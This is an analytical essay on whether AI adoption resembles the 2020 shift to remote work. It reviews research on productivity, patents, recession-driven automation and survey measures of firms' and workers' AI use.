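Firms sent people home in days, but they have spent years deciding how to organise the working week. In 2020 managers were already telling Barrero and colleagues that whole teams should come in on the same days. In May 2026 the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom was still making a similar case in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *America’s productivity boom started before AI*. He said people spend most of their office time on email and video calls, which they could do at home, and recommended two office days a week devoted to meetings and mentoring. More than half of Fortune 100 companies instead require full-time attendance. When people commute to an office to join video calls, their firm has adopted the technology without reorganising much around it.

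Buildings change even more slowly. At the end of 2024, homes near the centres of the largest cities still had a smaller premium over outlying homes than before the pandemic. Davis, Ghent and Gregory assume that housing takes ten years to adjust. In their model, high-skilled workers in jobs suited to remote work increase their days at home from 38% to 42% once people have room for proper home offices.

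New inventions also took years to build up. Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, searched 5.6 million US patent applications for 49 terms such as "video conferencing" and "telework". (This is Steven Davis of the remote work surveys, not Morris Davis of the productivity model.) The share of applications containing at least one term rose from 0.42% in 2019 to 0.72% in 2023, and in mid-2025 it was still about 50% above its pre-pandemic level. If companies had only been rushing to file nearly finished inventions, the share should have fallen back by 2022 or 2023. The share rose from about 0.5% to 0.8% among corporations but hardly changed among universities, which suggests that inventors were responding to market demand.

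The rise in matching patent applications looks real, but its size is uncertain because a keyword search counts inventions that merely mention remote workers along with those meant for them. Qualcomm, the company with the most matching applications, makes phone chips and may often cite video calls only as an example. Patent lawyers may also have started using fashionable terms. However, the share also rose in titles, where passing mentions are rarer, and the largest increase was in video telephony, from 24% to 31% of applications.

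The effect on productivity is the hardest to establish. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year over the past five years, compared with 1% for most of the 2010s, and Bloom argues that remote work is the most likely reason. He points to the timing, and to trials in which people working from home saved commuting time and wasted less time. Growth picked up before many workers used generative AI, so AI cannot explain the whole increase.

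In January 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found no clear effect of remote work on productivity, in a letter excerpted in Slashdot's *Remote Work Doesn't Seem To Affect Productivity, Fed Study Finds*. Productivity growth surged in 2020 and then fell back to roughly its earlier trend, a pattern they attribute mainly to the recession and recovery. The letter came too early to cover the strong growth since then, but it weakens Bloom's argument from timing, because the gains should have been visible when remote work was most common.

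The size of the effect is also a problem for Bloom's claim. An extra percentage point a year for five years would raise output per hour by about 5%. In 2021, Bloom and his co-authors estimated from workers' own reports that remote work would raise productivity by 2.7%, about half as much. Moving work home should also raise productivity only once, and the remote work share has not risen since 2023. Remote work could account for growth in 2025 or 2026 only if firms were still learning how to use it.

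## Does AI adoption resemble the pandemic case?

People who compare AI with the pandemic usually mean one of two things, either of which could be right without the other. Some say AI is like the virus, which spread almost unnoticed and then upended daily life within weeks. They are warning that change will come as a surprise. Others say AI is like Zoom, a usable tool that people ignored out of habit until something forced them to try it. They are explaining why change has been slow so far.

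### AI as the virus

*Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) is the best-known version of the virus comparison. Shumer, who runs a company that sells AI writing tools, asks readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He thinks AI is at the same stage now. His evidence comes mostly from his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find that the AI has written the app, clicked through it and fixed its faults. He expects people in law, medicine and accounting to have the same experience soon.

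His warning is mainly about what AI can do. He writes that the capability for massive disruption could arrive by the end of 2026, but that it will "take some time to ripple through the economy". He also expects liability and institutional inertia to slow the most regulated industries. So even he forecasts slower change than in the three weeks of March 2020.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objects that infections grew exponentially only at first and then levelled off, as they had to in a finite population. He expects AI to change society in a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks along the way. He is probably right, but an S-curve can level off after two years or after forty, so its shape is little evidence of how fast AI will spread. His stronger objection is that anyone could catch the virus, whereas AI coding tools change software companies first, and surgical patients still want a human surgeon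 to operate.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, reply that AI is a tool people choose to use and that nobody needs to hunker down as if for an epidemic. They mainly object to the essay's alarming tone, but their point also affects how fast AI could spread because, unlike catching a virus, adopting AI requires a firm to make a decision. Even in 2020, daily life changed within three weeks because governments and employers made decisions unusually fast. But employees often have less choice than Chilson and Frazier suggest, since their employer may decide for them.

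### AI as Zoom

The economist Daniel Susskind made an early version of the Zoom comparison in WIRED, two years before ChatGPT. In *Covid-19 has shown how easy it is to automate white-collar work* (Susskind, 2020), he recalls that doctors, teachers and lawyers had told him for years that their work could not move online. That work then moved online within weeks. Since many of the tools were years old, he concludes that the main barriers had been cultural.

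Susskind's evidence does not support the essay's title. A lawyer who argues a case by video is still arguing it, whereas automation would have software do some of the arguing. He concedes that "this is just working from home". He expected automation to follow for two reasons. Without a vaccine, firms would want machines that could not fall ill, and professionals who had seen their old objections fail would think more radically about their work. Vaccines arrived within months, which removed the first reason. The evidence for the second is mixed. He thought medicine was unlikely to return to its old ways, but most American Medicare visits went back to the clinic.

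The cultural explanation fits some of the resistance to AI. Shumer has a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons AI won't work at his firm, while the managing partner of another large firm uses it for hours every day. If two similar firms have the same tools and only one uses them, habit is a plausible cause of the difference.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argues in *Something big is happening in AI, but panic is the wrong reaction* (2026) that the largest cost of adopting AI is the time and effort a firm needs to configure it for its own work and keep it up to date. Most of that cost comes at the start, while the savings are uncertain and come years later, so a finance director has good reason to hesitate. The savings are also hard to collect. If AI takes over the reports that fill 20% of school principals' time, a school district can't employ a fifth fewer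 principals, because each school still needs one.

Cappelli also doubts that AI will keep getting cheaper, but this is the weaker part of his case. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. However, even if models get cheaper, firms still have to fit them into their operations, which took very little work for video calls in 2020.

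### A recession as the forcing event

If habit is part of the problem, a recession might break it. *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption* (Confino, 2024) reports this argument from Gita Gopinath, then the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund. She said that firms invest in automation in good years but keep their workers. In a recession they lay people off, and when demand returns they automate the work instead of rehiring.

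Baldwin (2020) adds in *Covid, hysteresis, and the future of work* that rehiring is a different decision from keeping an employee. A firm that has let someone go must pay to recruit and train a replacement, so it has a reason to compare that cost with the cost of software or a cheaper worker abroad.

Research on earlier downturns partly supports the idea. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that most of the loss of routine jobs in the United States happened in and around recessions. *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compared job advertisements across American cities and found that where the 2007–09 recession was worse, employers raised their skill requirements more and kept them higher until at least 2015. These employers also tended to invest more in equipment. But *Is Modern Technology Responsible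 for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) studied recoveries in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work did not generally regain jobs more slowly. The American pattern may therefore have other causes.

Baldwin expected the 2020 recession to push firms towards "white-collar robots", and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey also expected it to speed up automation, according to the New Statesman (2020). Instead, US unemployment fell below 4% by the end of 2021 and many employers struggled to hire. This is only weak evidence about AI, because the software of 2020 could not do most office tasks.

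A recession reduces sales however a firm works, whereas the lockdowns favoured remote work. It also leaves firms less money for the initial costs that Cappelli describes. A recession could well speed up automation over several years, mostly at firms that already have working AI systems, but it is much less likely to cause a jump within weeks.

### Did remote work prepare firms for AI?

The pandemic may have affected AI adoption directly. Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) tests whether firms that hired more remote workers during the pandemic later adopted more generative AI. He describes the study as the first, to his knowledge, to link the two directly, so there is still little research on this.

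He used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from January 2017 to September 2024, leaving out part-time jobs, internships and staffing agencies. For each firm, he measured the share of advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work from January 2021 to September 2022, stopping before the release of ChatGPT. He then measured the share that mentioned generative AI in the 12 months to September 2024.

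Simply comparing firms' remote work with their AI use would be misleading, because a technology-minded firm may embrace both, and because many tasks that people can do at home also suit AI. Schubert therefore uses an instrumental variable, something that pushed firms towards remote work but should have had no other effect on their use of AI. His instrument is the pressure to match what other local employers could offer. For example, an accounting firm in a city full of jobs that people can do from home has to offer remote work to attract staff, while a similar firm in a city with few such jobs faces less pressure. If the first firm later advertises more AI-related jobs, remote work is the likely reason, provided the cities do not differ in some other way that affects AI adoption.

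By this method, 10 percentage points more remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points across firms and by 0.7 points across occupations within the same firm. For a firm advertising 1,000 jobs, a 0.4-point increase means four more advertisements that mention generative AI. That is small in absolute terms but very large relative to the average firm, which mentioned it in only about 0.1% of its advertisements.

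The weak point is the assumption about cities. Schubert tests it by leaving out San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, and separately by using commuting times as the source of pressure. The effect remains in both tests. The pressure also does not predict which firms were already increasing their hiring for AI skills before the pandemic. The effect across firms depends heavily on the technology sector, and halves when that sector is left out. The effect within firms barely changes.

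Firms that hired more remote workers also began recruiting more data specialists and managers. Firms strong in those skills were more likely to hire for AI when they had a potential use for it. Executives credited existing data systems in 44% of the investor calls in which they discussed adopting generative AI. This is evidence against a purely cultural explanation, because a change in attitude alone would not give a firm those systems.

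More surprisingly, the effect was more than twice as large at firms that later required staff to come to the office. Schubert suggests that these firms found remote work difficult and turned to automation to avoid those difficulties, though he treats this as only suggestive.

Job advertisements don't measure AI use. They miss employees who start using a chatbot without telling anyone, and a firm may advertise for AI skills it then hardly uses. The data also end in September 2024, before the agents that now do Shumer's programming were available.

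### How much firms and workers use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Census Bureau survey and reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Most firms are tiny, so the employment-weighted figure of 32% is more informative about the economy. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions, most often sales and marketing, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

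The share of firms using AI has since risen to 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 41% across six surveys.

Comparisons over longer periods can mislead because the Census Bureau has changed its question. Its figure for AI adoption was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. Measured adoption jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*, and a reader unaware of the change might mistake this for a Zoom-like surge. Since 19 October 2026, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence",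 which may affect the answers again.

Firms' plans don't show a surge either. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis study that TechInformed summarises. Firms' plans in autumn 2019 would have been much further from the actual level of remote work in spring 2020.

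Surveys of workers give higher numbers than the Census figures. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a national survey whose results the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The gap exists partly because one large firm can contain thousands of users, and because employees may use AI even if their firm hasn't adopted it.

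In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But for fewer than 3% of tasks, most of the people who do the task use AI for it. The highest rate is about 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is lower still. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The 6.3% works out to about a sixth of working hours for the 39% who had used it in the past week. Executives seem to use it less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found average use of 1.5 hours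 a week, although 69% of their firms used AI.

The closest pandemic equivalent to AI's share of working hours is the remote work share:

| | Remote work share | Working hours with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth | About 0.5 points a year before 2020 | About 1.5 points a year, late 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Sudden jump | From 7% in 2019 to 61.5% in May 2020 | None so far |
| Latest level | About 26% (July 2026) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

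AI use is growing about three times as fast as remote work did before the pandemic. If it kept adding 1.5 percentage points a year, it would reach today's remote work share in about 13 years. This is a poor forecast, since growth may speed up or slow down, but it shows how far AI use is from a jump like the one remote work made in 2020.

The two measures are only roughly comparable. The remote work share counts whole days and records where people worked. The AI figure counts hours. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that the economists ask users to choose a range of hours and use its midpoint as the estimate. Someone can also work at home and use AI in the same hour. More importantly, hours of use may be a poor measure of how much AI gets done. If an agent builds an app while Shumer is away from his desk for four hours, the survey may record only the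 few minutes he spent describing the app.

Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far. They still expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually.

### Which causes of the 2020 jump apply to AI

Remote work jumped in 2020 partly because the tools already worked, and this is the cause that AI most clearly shares. But Zoom was a fairly settled product by 2020, while Shumer expects today's models to be obsolete within a year and the workflows around them to need rebuilding. Firms therefore have some reason to wait before redesigning their work around any particular system.

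An individual can start using AI cheaply, since a subscription to a leading chatbot costs about $20 a month, but learning to use it well takes time. Shumer recommends experimenting for an hour a day for six months, or about 180 hours, whereas people spent an average of 14 hours adapting to remote work in 2020. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, although this may be because the keenest people started first. Firms face much higher costs, for the reasons Cappelli gives.

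The coordination effect is weaker for AI, because a chatbot can help an accountant whose clients have never tried one. This makes it easier for individuals to start, but one firm's use of AI also gives its clients and suppliers less reason to adopt it too.

Nobody has made everyone try AI, so mistaken beliefs about it can last. Shumer and Coogan agree at least that many people still judge AI by early versions that made obvious mistakes. A firm that tested a chatbot in 2023 and gave up has learned little about the systems of 2026.

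Rules still limit AI use in some jobs. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although one common measure of what AI could do predicts 61%. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules, along with modest technical skills, may partly explain such gaps in clerical work. During the pandemic, Medicare quickly lifted limits on telehealth, but no emergency has pushed regulators to do the same for AI.

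AI adoption lacks the most important cause of the shift to remote work, because a firm that ignores AI can still serve its customers as it did before. Rivals could put pressure on such a firm by using AI to charge much less, but customers usually leave over months or years. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues do not appear to expect such pressure soon. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years.
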